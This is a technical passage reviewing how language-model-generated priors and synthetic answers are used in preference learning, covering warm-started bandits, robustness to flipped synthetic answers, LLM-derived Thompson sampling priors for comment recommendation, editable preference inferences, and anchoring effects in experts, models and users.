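$$\lVert\hat\theta_t-\theta^\star\rVert_{V_t} \le \beta_t + \mathcal{B}_0$$

The left-hand side is the remaining error, weighted by $V_t$, the precision accumulated so far from synthetic and real answers together. The term $\beta_t$ comes from noise in the real feedback. An untrained bandit starts with every coefficient at zero and a precision of 1, so its own prior error is simply the length of the true coefficient vector, $\lVert\theta^\star\rVert_2$. The warm start has the better guarantee if

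$$\mathcal{B}_0 < \lVert\theta^\star\rVert_2$$

The condition compares two worst-case guarantees, so a warm start that fails it may still help. That probably happened often. Bayley and colleagues estimated the left-hand side at 44 to 62 on the vaccine survey. They didn't calculate the right-hand side, but coefficients that predict an outcome between 0 and 1 would seldom have a length near 44. The warm starts on that survey still worked.

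The analysis is more useful for separating kinds of error. Suppose the simulated users have the right preferences, but someone reverses a share $p$ of their answers. With plenty of synthetic data, the expected squared prior error is at most about

$$4p^2\,\theta^{\star\top}X^{\top}X\,\theta^\star + \sigma_s^2\,\mathrm{tr}(XA_0^{-1}X^{\top})$$

where $\sigma_s^2$ measures the random noise in the synthetic answers. The second term, which comes from that noise, can never exceed $\sigma_s^2$ times the number of coefficients. The first comes from the reversals and grows in proportion to the number of synthetic answers, because $X^{\top}X$ does. The same happens if nobody tampers with the answers but the simulated users have different preferences from real ones, with coefficients $\theta^\star + \Delta$. Extra answers then bring the prior's centre closer to $\theta^\star + \Delta$ and make the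 learner surer of it.

Suppose real travellers like quiet carriages, with a coefficient of 0.3, while simulated travellers slightly dislike them, with a coefficient of −0.2. If each answer is equally informative, the learner's estimate is the weighted average

$$\frac{-0.2N + 0.3n}{N+n}$$

which becomes positive only when $n$ exceeds two-thirds of $N$. After 1,000 synthetic answers, the learner needs about 670 real ones to discover that people like quiet carriages. After 10,000, it needs about 6,700, and until then it will keep recommending the noisier carriage when everything else is equal.

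### Flipping the answers

Bayley and colleagues tested how much error a warm start can tolerate by flipping between 0% and 70% of the synthetic answers. They used the vaccine survey and two others, in which Americans chose between hypothetical immigrants to admit or between holiday destinations in the United States. They simulated users with GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two open 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. For each combination of survey and model, they trained bandits on 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000 answers and averaged the results over ten runs.

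In a choice between two options, flipping a fraction $p$ of the answers changes an option's share of the vote from $s$ to $(1-2p)s + p$. If 80% of simulated users prefer one vaccine, its share falls to 62% when 30% of answers are flipped, 50% when half are flipped, and 38% when 70% are flipped. In the last case, the bandit learns the opposite of the model's original answers.

The table shows the percentage by which a warm start with GPT-4o's answers reduced regret on the vaccine survey. Negative numbers mean the bandit did worse than with no training.

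| Answers flipped | 1,000 answers | 3,000 answers | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.8 | 10.9 | 11.5 |
| 10% | 6.5 | 10.5 | 10.4 |
| 20% | 5.1 | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| 30% | 4.2 | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| 40% | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 50% | −3.9 | −5.0 | −7.8 |
| 60% | −4.8 | −10.9 | −21.5 |
| 70% | −7.9 | −19.5 | −32.4 |

There was still a clear benefit with 30% of the answers flipped, almost none at 40%, and harm at 50%. Regret here includes every choice the bandit got wrong, even those no learner could have predicted, so the percentage changes in regret understate the effect on avoidable mistakes.

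More synthetic answers helped when most of them were right and did more damage when most were wrong. With 70% flipped, 10,000 answers raised regret four times as much as 1,000 did. The 50% row shows the prior's hidden strength most clearly. Flipping half the answers removes all their information, yet the bandit does worse than an untrained one because it starts with small, arbitrary coefficients weighted as heavily as if thousands of people had confirmed them.

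Bayley and colleagues also tried replacing answers at random instead of flipping them. Even with 70% replaced, a warm start was never clearly worse than a cold one, and they conclude that bandits tolerate random errors well. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because with two options, half of the random replacements match the original answer. Replacing 70% is therefore equivalent to flipping 35%, a level at which flipped answers still helped too, and replacing every answer would have been equivalent to flipping half.

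### Simulated users who are wrong from the start

Flipping is an artificial error because language models' mistakes tend to depend on the question and the person. For example, a model that is right about vaccine efficacy may be wrong about country of origin for one group of people. The results without flipping are therefore closer to what a designer would face. The table gives the percentage reduction in regret with 10,000 answers, followed by the estimated prior error in brackets.

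| Model | Vaccines | Immigration | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.5 (44.4) | 0.5 (56.2) | 3.8 (26.9) |
| Llama 3.1 | 10.6 (46.2) | −1.4 (59.2) | 0.8 (28.2) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.5 (51.0) | 0.0 (57.1) | 2.6 (28.1) |
| Qwen3 | 7.1 (62.3) | 0.2 (56.9) | −2.5 (28.9) |

Only the vaccine survey, which Alamdari and colleagues had used to develop the method, showed large benefits. On immigration, any difference the models made could be due to chance. All four did slightly worse with 10,000 answers than with 1,000, as one would expect if the simulated preferences were somewhat wrong. On travel, even though nobody had tampered with the data, Qwen3's answers increased regret slightly at every training size, by 1.4% to 2.5%, and Llama's increased it by about as much with 1,000 or 3,000 answers.

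The travel prompt may be part of the problem. It asked the model to imagine planning a holiday when some states had recently passed policies that weaken democratic principles, the subject of the original survey. A model that has just read about these policies could easily give them more weight than a person choosing a beach would. In *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits*, Pershin, Golovanov and colleagues (2026) count each synthetic answer as only a fraction of a real one. They found that the prompt's wording determined whether GPT-4o-mini helped. In a news recommendation task, asking how likely a reader was to click on each article cut regret from 32 to 26 over 100 rounds, while asking what reward each unchosen article would have produced raised it to 35. They ran each version only once, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

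The thresholds from the vaccine survey don't carry over either. On immigration, when 30% of 10,000 answers were flipped, bandits trained on any of the four models' answers had more regret than an untrained bandit. On travel, GPT-4o's answers still appeared to help slightly when half of 10,000 were flipped. That benefit can't come from knowledge in the answers, which suggests that differences of one or two percent on travel are mostly noise.

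Within each survey, the prior error ranks the four models in the same order as their results. This supports the theory, though the differences on immigration are too small for their order to mean much. The prior error can't be compared across surveys, since it was lowest on travel even though the benefits there were much smaller than on vaccines. Calculating it also requires an estimate of real people's coefficients, so a designer can use it to explain a failure afterwards but not to predict one before collecting human data.

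Nor can a designer rely on a model's past performance. Bayley and colleagues had also collected answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo about nine months earlier. With 1,000 answers on immigration, the older version reduced regret by 13.0% and the newer one by 0.9%. On vaccines, the figures were 17.6% and 7.2%. (For 10,000 answers on vaccines, the results for the two versions are identical down to the margins of error, which looks like a copying mistake.)

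A bandit algorithm could in principle detect from real feedback that its training data were misleading. But *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data* (2025) shows that, without outside information, no algorithm can both take full advantage of earlier data when they are helpful and, when they are misleading, do as well as if it had ignored them. In *Online Bandits with (Biased) Offline Data* (2024), the outside information is an upper limit on how far off the earlier data can be for each option. For simulated users, a designer would have to get that limit from real people's answers to similar questions.

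### Priors for comments

A designer can set the prior's weight explicitly instead of leaving it implicit in the synthetic answers. Lee and Kang (2026) did this in *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation*, working on a large South Korean online comics platform that shows users other readers' comments to interest them in new titles. The options are the comments, and the unknown quantity is each comment's click rate.

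GPT-4.1 read each comment and gave it a score resembling a click rate. Lee and Kang then adjusted the score in one of two ways, either for the comment's likely appeal to men or women, or for how well it expressed what was distinctive about the comic. They turned the adjusted score $\mu$ into a Beta prior with

$$\alpha_0 = 1 + \mathrm{round}(40\mu), \qquad \beta_0 = 1 + \mathrm{round}(40(1-\mu))$$

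so a comment with a score of 0.2 starts with Beta(9, 33). The number 40 is the prior's strength, measured in times the platform has shown the comment. The typical comment appeared 12 times a week, at which point the prior still had about 77% of the weight. To choose what to show, the system uses *Thompson sampling*: it draws one random click rate from each comment's posterior and displays the ten comments with the highest draws. Comments with uncertain click rates sometimes draw a high number, which gives them a chance to prove themselves.

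For four weeks in March and April 2026, the platform randomly assigned about 595,000 users to each prior and the same number to a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1). Overall, the click rate was 1.5% higher with the gender-based prior than with the uniform one, a difference that could be due to chance, and 5.7% lower with the content-based prior. The effects varied with how often the platform had already shown a comment.

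| Earlier showings | Gender-based prior | Content-based prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | No significant change | No significant change |
| 10–49 | +9.5% | +7.8% |
| 200 or more | +3.1% | −4.2% |

Both priors therefore helped most when feedback was scarce but not absent. These figures are less reliable than the overall ones because each prior influences which comments reach each level of exposure. With either prior, the system also showed fewer distinct comments. A system that learns only from what it shows then has fewer chances to detect that the model underrated a comment.

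The uniform prior was a weak baseline because it implies a 50% click rate, when fewer than 2% of users clicked. The model's scores were also much too high, since the prompt gave 0.10 to 0.30 as the range for typical comments. Lee and Kang did not test a prior set to the platform's average click rate, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the model's ability to tell good comments from bad. The model did have some of this ability, since comments with higher gender-adjusted scores got more clicks under the uniform prior.

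Each of these priors describes how one of eight groups, defined by gender and age, responds to a single comment, so none describes an individual. A reader's clicks update the estimate for the whole group, and someone who has ignored every sentimental comment for a month still gets the same click-rate estimates as everyone else in the group. The only personalization comes from a separate ranking system, which picks 50 titles for each user beforehand.

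## Priors built from the user's own words

A reader who is tired of sentimental comments could say so, and a language model could convert this into a form that a preference-learning algorithm can use. In such systems, the model mainly interprets what one person says and supplies less information about what people usually want.

### OPEN

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) describes OPEN, a system that combines GPT-4 with a Bayesian learner. GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter, such as whether a news article discusses science. The Bayesian learner tracks the probabilities and picks the questions, which GPT-4 then puts into ordinary English.

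The utility of an article $x$ is $\theta^{\top}\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ lists its features and $\theta$ the user's coefficients, and the two-option logit formula turns utilities into choice probabilities. GPT-4 also ranks the features by importance, and the rank $i$ sets the spread of the prior:

$$\theta_i = w_i z_i, \qquad z_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad w_i = 1.2 - 0.12\,i$$

If the ranks run from 0 to 9, the top feature has ten times the spread of the bottom one. Every coefficient is centred on zero, so the ranking indicates how much people are likely to differ over a feature, but not whether they like it.

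Each question offers two options with two features apiece, which makes 990 possible pairs. The learner asks the question $q$ with the highest *expected information gain*,

$$\text{EIG}(q) = H[\theta] - \mathbb{E}_{y\mid q}\big[H[\theta \mid y, q]\big]$$

where $H$ is entropy and $y$ is the answer. Take the assistant that gave the time-minded traveller a probability of 0.8. Its entropy is 0.50, and asking about the train and the car would reduce it to 0.37 on average, even though the answer "car" would raise it to 0.69. The greedy persona interview works similarly but measures uncertainty about future answers instead of coefficients.

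In the human study, about 40 people per version answered questions for five minutes and then chose one New York Times article from each of 15 pairs. Handa and colleagues scored each version by its gain in accuracy since the start of the conversation, added up over time so that early gains counted more. OPEN did best. Its predictions improved more than GPT-4's from the same questions and answers, and its questions were more useful than the comparisons GPT-4 chose by itself. The results were much worse when users saw the questions as raw lists of features.

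The score probably makes OPEN look better than it is. A prior centred on zero gives every article a 0.5 chance of winning, so OPEN starts at chance level. GPT-4 may start higher because it has some information about what people like to read, which leaves it less room to improve. For the same reason, the score can't show whether the ranking made a good prior, and no version without the ranking was tested for comparison.

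Handa and colleagues also asked users to rank the ten features themselves. These rankings predicted the users' choices poorly, and OPEN's learned coefficients did better. People seem to find it easier to say what matters to them than how much. The question may also have contributed to the poor predictions, since someone could rank celebrity news high because they strongly dislike it.

### From a conversation to a prior

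Eichelbeck and colleagues adapted OPEN's ranking to *preferential Bayesian optimization*, a method that searches for a person's best option by having them compare pairs. It usually represents utility by a *Gaussian process*, a distribution over functions that gives similar options similar utilities. The next pair of homes is the one that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{u(x),\, u(x')\}\big]$$

the expected utility of the better home. This rule favours pairs that contain a promising home, whereas OPEN's favours pairs that teach it the most.

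The design begins with an interview of at most five questions. From it, a language model returns a ranking of 12 features and some limits, such as a maximum price. The program then draws a single set of weights,

$$w_i \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0,\; \frac{s_i^2}{\max_j s_j^2}\cdot\frac{1}{r_i}\right)$$

where $r_i$ is the feature's rank and $s_i^2$ its variance across homes. The weights decide which home wins in each of five random pairs, and the learner treats those five results as the user's own answers. The prior therefore counts for about five comparisons against the 25 that follow, which is sensibly modest.

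The prior's content is harder to defend. OPEN keeps many draws from its zero-centred prior, and they balance out. Eichelbeck and colleagues use a single draw, so a user whose top priority is a low price has an even chance of starting with a weight that favours expensive homes. They also define the variances before rescaling the data, which makes this worse. In the Madrid data, the standard deviation is 417,074 for price in euros and 1.24 for the number of rooms. If the code follows the formula, price gets nearly all the weight even when the user ranks it last, and that weight is equally likely to favour cheap or expensive homes.

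This version still ended far more accurate than the one in which the model stated the weights directly. Knowledge of the user's tastes is unlikely to explain the difference, but a confident, wrong starting estimate in the direct version might. The problem may be specific to one model, because the gap with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, was only 1.5 percentage points, well within the margins of error. The handwritten prior did almost as well, but it isn't a clean comparison because it came with wider limits on which homes the system could show.

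In these tests, the model read a short description of an invented home-seeker and returned the ranking and limits at once, without any conversation. The answers to the comparisons were later generated from the same description. The invented student, for example, is on a tight budget but names no figure. The prompt still requested a maximum price and a minimum living area, so any number the model returned was a guess. A wrong limit can do more harm than a wrong weight because the system searches only within the limits, and the student's choices may never reveal that a suitable flat lay just outside them.

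### Editing what the learner infers

Someone who picks a comedy over a thriller may like jokes or dislike tension, and the choice alone doesn't show which. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) let the person say which. They had a language model list reasons for choosing either option in 100 pairs and condense those reasons into ten named dimensions, such as humour or emotional depth. After each choice, the system displays what it would infer about the person on the three dimensions where the options differ most, for instance that the person isn't into action. Some participants could affirm or remove each statement, while others could move it to any of five levels, from "prefer to skip" to "love".

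The average level for each dimension, with removed statements counted as zero, gives a vector $\bar\theta$. The estimate of the person's coefficients is the $\theta$ that minimises

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\sigma\big((2y_t-1)\,u_t^{\top}\theta\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta-\bar\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $u_t$ is the difference between the two options in choice $t$, $y_t$ is 1 if the person took the first and 0 otherwise, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The sum is the usual logit likelihood. Completing the square combines the other two terms into one Gaussian prior with centre $\mu\bar\theta/(\lambda+\mu)$ and precision $\lambda+\mu$, so a larger $\mu$ gives the statements more weight.

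In two preregistered experiments, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose films, each making 20 choices. The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points, when the system predicted each choice from that person's other choices.

| Change to the system | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random ones, choices only | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding statements that people affirmed or removed | +4.5 | −0.7 |
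| Adding statements that people could move to another level | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The model's biggest contribution was the list of dimensions. The statements helped in three cases out of four, but only after Wojtowicz and colleagues had tuned $\mu$ on other participants. With the values the live system used, 2 for dilemmas and 1 for films, the statements added 1.8 and 1.1 points on dilemmas and 0.1 and 0.5 on films, and only the 1.8-point gain was statistically significant. The researchers recommend a pilot with about 50 people to set $\mu$ in a new domain. Without one, it would be hard to know how much weight an assistant for a new kind of product should give its users' statements.

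In all four cases, participants preferred the profile that included their feedback, even for films with affirmed statements, where accuracy did not improve. Their approval is weak evidence that a profile is right, and people may accept a statement merely because it is on the screen.

### Counting one person's evidence twice

Write $s$ for what a person has said and $D$ for their choices. Bayes' rule gives

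$$p(\theta \mid s, D) \propto p(D \mid \theta, s)\; p(s \mid \theta)\; p(\theta)$$

A system that builds a prior from $s$ and then updates it in the ordinary way replaces $p(D \mid \theta, s)$ with $p(D \mid \theta)$. This is correct only if the statement doesn't help predict the choices once we know the person's coefficients. A traveller who had a miserable drive last week may complain about driving and take the train today, and both the complaint and the choice would overstate their lasting dislike of driving.

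Statements inferred from the user's choices are harder to handle. Suppose an assistant assigns equal probability to the user being time-minded or cost-minded, and the user takes the train. The probability that the user is time-minded rises to 0.80. The assistant then displays "You care about time", and the user clicks yes. If the click counts as much as another train trip, the probability rises to 0.94. But if either kind of traveller would have clicked yes, it should stay at 0.80.

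*From Weights to Words* runs this risk by design, because the system pre-selects every level from the choice the person has just made. For someone who affirms everything, $\bar\theta$ is an average of the same differences $u_t$ that already appear in the likelihood, and it points roughly where the choices alone would have moved the estimate. The system then stretches or shrinks the raw average $\bar\theta_{\text{raw}}$ to the length of $\hat\theta_{\text{data}}$, the estimate from choices alone:

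$$\bar\theta = \frac{\lVert\hat\theta_{\text{data}}\rVert}{\lVert\bar\theta_{\text{raw}}\rVert}\,\bar\theta_{\text{raw}}$$

The result isn't strictly a prior, because it depends on the user's answers. Tuning $\mu$ on other people's choices is a reasonable remedy, because it discounts statements that add little. But it applies the same discount to everyone, even though a person who clicks yes 60 times gives the system much less information than one who corrects half the statements.

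The experiments did not include a prior that the software builds from its own pre-selected levels, with no human input, so they cannot separate the two sources of improvement. If such a prior raised accuracy by as much, the gain would come from reusing the choices, not from what people said. The data from the choices-only group would be enough to check this. It is also unclear whether the system removed the statements attached to a choice from the prior before predicting that choice. If it didn't, the prior contained information about the answer. Affirmed statements produced no gain on films, which is evidence against a large leak. But on dilemmas, affirmed statements, which stay closest to the choices, produced a larger gain than statements people could freely change.

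*LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to read everything a user has written and predict which option the user would prefer in up to 64 pairs per round. It then fits a Gaussian process to these predictions. On average over ten simulated problems, such as designing a safer car, one user message per round could produce better results than 8 to 16 direct comparisons, especially early on.

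One message can provide as much information as several comparisons, since "safety matters far more to me than weight" settles many pairs. But the number of labels depends on the designer's budget, not on how much the user said, as with the synthetic answers that train bandits. Suppose a traveller is willing to pay "a bit more" to arrive sooner, and the model interprets this as 20 francs. Dozens of labels may then repeat that guess. The Gaussian process models the noise in each label separately, so if the guess is wrong, it would treat the repeated error as dozens of independent pieces of evidence.

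The estimate that a user's words are as informative as 8 to 16 observed choices is probably too high for real people as well. A language model played the users, and its prompt described the true utility function in words. Few travellers have such a description of themselves, and the instructions that Ellis and Huang's participants wrote were only about as informative as two observed choices.

The user's words can also serve as evidence for updating a prior, instead of as the prior itself. The system in *Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (2024) keeps a belief about each item and updates it after every reply, using a score for how well the item's description fits what the user said. This shows how much each reply changes the belief, but successive replies may still not be independent. In tests with simulated users, *Beyond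 expert users* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 used 20% of its questions to confirm preferences that users had already stated clearly. A system that treated these confirmations as new evidence would become more confident without gaining any information.

### What the person never said

A model's summary of a conversation can also include things the person didn't say. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) gave five current models a chat about an everyday task, such as a parking form, in which the user mentioned getting anxious and being hopeless with numbers and forms. The models then wrote notes for later use. Depending on the model, 78% to 100% of the notes recorded the remark, often as a general trait. GPT-6 Luna's note added an instruction to use "gentle, reassuring language", which the user had not requested. A learner that took its prior from such a note could not separate the user's remark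 from the model's addition.

Showing people the inferences, as Wojtowicz and colleagues do, is the best safeguard in these studies, but people can correct only what the system displays. It shows three dimensions per choice, all from the model's list of ten, so someone who picks films by their length cannot say so. A dimension that never appears keeps a value of zero in $\bar\theta$, and the formula pulls its coefficient towards zero as strongly as if the person had chosen "indifferent". Removing the inference "You love humour" also sets that dimension to zero, although the person may hate comedies or like them a little.

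A conversation will usually leave many of the user's preferences unstated. In *Beyond expert users*, no model recovered more than 54% of the simulated user's preferences, even with all its turns. A prior built from a conversation should therefore be narrow where the person was explicit and wide where the model filled a gap. Eichelbeck and colleagues' formula sets the spread by rank and variance, and Wojtowicz and colleagues use one $\mu$ for every dimension, so neither method distinguishes what the person said from what the model filled in.

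## Anchoring in experts, models and users

If an assistant shows a user its guess about them and then asks for a correction, the guess may influence the user's answer. This is a form of *anchoring*, in which a number or suggestion seen first pulls later judgements towards it. Anchoring can also affect the expert or language model that supplies the prior, and so distort the prior itself.

### First numbers in expert elicitation

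In the classic experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. People who saw the wheel stop at 10 estimated 25%, and people who saw it stop at 65 estimated 45%, according to Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. Psychologists measure such effects with the *anchoring index*:

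$$\text{AI} = \frac{\text{estimate after high anchor} - \text{estimate after low anchor}}{\text{high anchor} - \text{low anchor}}$$

The anchoring index is 0 if the anchors make no difference and 1 if the estimates move as far as the anchors do. For the wheel of fortune, it is 20/55, or 0.36. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.4 to 0.6 as the usual range in human studies. Expertise, incentives to be accurate and knowing about anchoring don't remove the effect, so a warning at the start of an elicitation session is unlikely to be enough.

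In an elicitation, the anchor is usually the expert's own first number or a colleague's. Suppose the transport economist's best guess is that an hour of a commuter's time is worth 30 francs. When the facilitator asks for the extremes, the economist may adjust up and down from 30 and stop too soon, perhaps at 20 and 45. Asking for the plausible range first, as SHELF does, avoids this. Veen, Stoel and colleagues (2017), in *Proposal for a Five-Step Method to Elicit Expert Judgment*, also have experts give a minimum and a maximum before placing any chips between the two.

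This order replaces one anchor with two, the ends of the range. They are meant to pull in opposite directions and make the expert think about both, but an expert who simply split the economist's range of 5 to 120 francs would give a median of 62.5, twice as high as the one they believe. Private judgements also protect experts from anchoring on a number that a senior colleague says aloud, but only until the discussion starts. If an expert then moves towards the group, as one did in the motor neurone disease study, the cause could be a good argument or the sight of everyone else's curves.

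There is little evidence that these two steps work, and Bojke and colleagues found similarly little for nearly every step of elicitation. Veen and colleagues studied whether experts could use the five-step method and whether it represented their beliefs faithfully, but they did not study whether the order of questions reduced anchoring. The case for asking about the range first therefore rests mostly on general laboratory research on anchoring.

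### Numbers in a model's prompt

Irrelevant numbers can also anchor language models, but how strongly depends on what the models already know. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked six model configurations 50 factual questions, each preceded by a number, supposedly from a random-number generator, that was either 1.5 times the true answer or two-thirds of it. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had an anchoring index of 0.946 on a logarithmic scale, so its estimates were typically about 2.2 times as high after the high number as after the low one. For gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model, the index was 0.039, a difference of about 3%.

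Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol also moved little. However, GPT-6.1 Sol knew so many of the answers in a trial run that Jhang dropped the formal test of anchoring for it. A model that remembers the right answer doesn't need a hint, so these results are weak evidence of how much a model would move on questions it can't answer from memory.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested that case with gpt-oss-120b. On general knowledge, the model's median index was exactly 0. On invented quantities, such as facts about commodities that don't exist, it was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model more or less repeated the anchor. Telling the model it was in a study of anchoring made no useful difference. Bose points out that repeating the anchor may not be a bias here, because the model had no other information.

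Anchoring harms a prior either way. Published studies provide a lot of evidence about what commuters pay to save time, but a stranger's taste for a product launched last week is much closer to an invented quantity.

The kind of anchor also matters. Huang and colleagues tested 11 models, mostly older ones, with two kinds. One was an unrelated statement, such as where a slot machine had stopped, placed before a question about the weight of a pelican. The other was a comparison, in which the model first said whether the answer was higher or lower than a given number. They counted a question as anchored if the shift was statistically significant and fairly large. For GPT-4o, unrelated numbers anchored 13% of questions and comparisons anchored 37%. With both kinds combined, the share ranged across models from 22% for a large Qwen3 model that reasoned before answering to 61% for a tiny Qwen2.5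 model.

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, studied small models and found that high and low anchors affect the answer through largely the same internal pathways. The pathways were less similar between a model's original version and the version trained to follow instructions, so a fix that works on one may fail on the other.

### Example distributions and earlier answers

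Elicitation prompts often include an example answer, such as "mean 40, standard deviation 10", to show the model the format. Those numbers can also influence the model's answer, because they are reasonable evidence of what a sensible answer looks like. The example standard deviation may do more harm than the example mean, because models' standard deviations are already less reliable than their means.

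None of these experiments varied an example distribution, so the size of the effect is unknown. The prompt for Lee and Kang's comment recommender suggested a typical range, and the recommender's inflated click rates hint at the effect.

An analyst can check for anchoring by running the same prompt with different example values. If an example mean of 20 francs produces an answer of 34 and an example mean of 80 produces 46, the anchoring index is 12/60, or 0.2. The average of the two answers is still pulled towards 50, the average of the examples. Showing the format with blanks instead of numbers is safer.

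Earlier answers are harder to leave out, because a prompt that asks a model to revise its distribution has to include the first one. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 became more or less confident when they built on their own earlier answers. The results differed by model.

Kapetanovic and colleagues measured how earlier scores affect models that grade texts from 0 to 5. They added a random score below 4, presented as the result of an earlier attempt, to prompts asking for grades on 20 fixed texts. Seven of the eight models then gave lower grades, with drops of 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. On one text, GPT-4.1's average fell from 5.00 to 4.36, and an earlier score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9. The prompt also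 described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number, so the earlier score may not have caused the whole shift.

Several groups have tried to reduce anchoring in models. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), for example, gave models larger reasoning budgets.

| Countermeasure | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | Kapetanovic and colleagues | GPT-4.1's shift on one text grew from −0.43 to −0.63 |
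| Warning to disregard earlier scores | Kapetanovic and colleagues | Shift of −0.46 on the same text |
| Warning to disregard earlier labels | Kapetanovic and colleagues | A wrong label cost GPT-4.1 no accuracy, compared with 7.8 points without the warning |
| More reasoning | *The Long Road to the Same Answer* | No reduction |
| Restating the anchor before answering | *The Long Road to the Same Answer* | Less anchoring on all five questions, but not significantly |
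| Setting a standard before answering | Huang and colleagues | Anchored questions fell from 35% to 25% for Llama 3.1 8B but not for Qwen2.5 7B |
| Background knowledge in the prompt | Huang and colleagues | Anchored questions rose from 35% to 51% for Llama and stayed at 40% for Qwen |
| Five weighted estimates instead of one | Jhang | Index fell from 0.95 to 0.34 for Qwen3-8B but rose from 0.04 to 0.20 for gpt-oss-120b |

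Huang and colleagues recommend reasoning because the two reasoning models in their test were anchored least often. But those models also differed from the others in size and training, and *The Long Road to the Same Answer* varied the amount of reasoning and found no benefit. The last row of the table is relevant to eliciting a distribution, since five estimates with weights form a rough one. In a later experiment with probability problems, Jhang found that asking for weights as well as estimates raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points.

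No countermeasure worked everywhere. Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that the direct safeguard is to keep irrelevant earlier judgements out of the prompt. When a revision step makes this impossible, an analyst can at least compare the revised prior with one produced in a fresh session.

### Predictions shown to users

Recommender systems have shown people guesses about their tastes for decades, and several experiments have measured the influence of those guesses. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences? (2013)* reports three laboratory experiments, two of them on television programmes. People's own ratings shifted towards the predicted rating they saw on the screen, even though they had just watched what they were rating.

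*Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay (2017)* found a similar effect on how much people would pay for a digital song. The amount changed with the randomly assigned recommendation they saw. A random recommendation contains no information about the listener, so a learner that treated those amounts as evidence of taste would partly be learning the effect of its own random recommendations.

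*You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes a field experiment by Guy Aridor and others on MovieLens, a film recommendation site, in which recommendations changed what members expected of films they had not seen and which films they watched.

These experiments used ratings and recommendations with little explanation. An assistant that defends its guess in fluent prose might anchor users more strongly, or might make it easier for them to spot a mistake. Wojtowicz and colleagues' experiments with editable inferences are closer to this situation, but each inference followed from the person's own choice, so the experiments can't show how many people would have accepted a wrong one.

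### An answer that repeats the prior

If a user's answer depends partly on a guess that the assistant displayed, that part of the answer comes from the prior, but an ordinary learner counts it as new evidence. The learner's estimate can then narrow around a mistake, even if the prior was reasonably wide.

Take the assistant whose prior puts 0.8 on the time-minded traveller, and suppose the new user is really cost-minded. Left alone, this user takes the train on 20% of trips, while a time-minded user would take it on 80%. The assistant now highlights the train every time. On a share $a$ of trips, the user accepts the highlighted option without thinking, and on the rest chooses as usual. If $p$ is the user's normal probability of taking the train, the new probability is

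$$P(\text{train}) = a + (1-a)\,p$$

With $a = 0.5$, the cost-minded user takes the train on 60% of trips. A learner that ignores the highlighting multiplies the odds of "time-minded" by 4 after each train trip and divides them by 4 after each car trip. After 20 trips, 12 of them by train, the odds have risen from 4 to 1,024, and the probability of the wrong type from 0.8 to 0.999. The user took most of the train trips because the assistant suggested them, so they only appear to confirm the prior.

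The table compares this with other ways of running the same 20 trips, using the average number of train trips in each case.

| What the assistant displays | What the learner assumes about the pull | Train trips | Probability of the wrong type |
|---|---|---|---|
| No highlighting | None | 4 | Under 0.001 |
| Train always highlighted | None | 12 | 0.999 |
| Train or car highlighted at random | None | 7 | 0.001 |
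| Train always highlighted | $a = 0.5$ (correct) | 12 | 0.008 |
| Train always highlighted | $a = 0.2$ (too low) | 12 | 0.61 |

More data would not correct the learner's error in the second row. Once $a$ exceeds 0.375, the cost-minded user takes the train more often than the car, and each further trip, on average, makes the learner more certain of the wrong answer. With a weaker pull, the learner eventually reaches the right answer but needs more trips to do so.

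### Limiting the pull

Asking people for their own judgment before showing them a model's prediction is the cleanest remedy for anchoring, and it can also provide useful evidence. Chen and colleagues studied 551 cases in which MovieLens members predicted their own rating of a film they said they hadn't seen, then rated it at least a day later. The members' predictions correlated at 0.69 with their later ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for recommenders the researchers trained. Adding a member's prediction to all the information available to the automated systems reduced the squared error by 26%.

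A member's own prediction might also anchor their later rating. To check, Chen and colleagues looked at films that members had rated years earlier but now reported as unseen. The new predictions could not have influenced those old ratings, and the two had a correlation of 0.67. However, some members may have partly remembered the films, and the machines predicted these ratings at least as well as the members did.

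Asking first has two drawbacks. Members ignored 98.8% of the prompts, and the 551 cases come from 26,020 predictions, because people rate only the films they watch. People also don't always know in advance what they will like: *Do Social Explanations Work? (2013)* found a low correlation between people's ratings of a musical artist before and after listening. A sensible compromise for an assistant is to ask first about the few trade-offs that matter most and to record which answers came before any suggestion.

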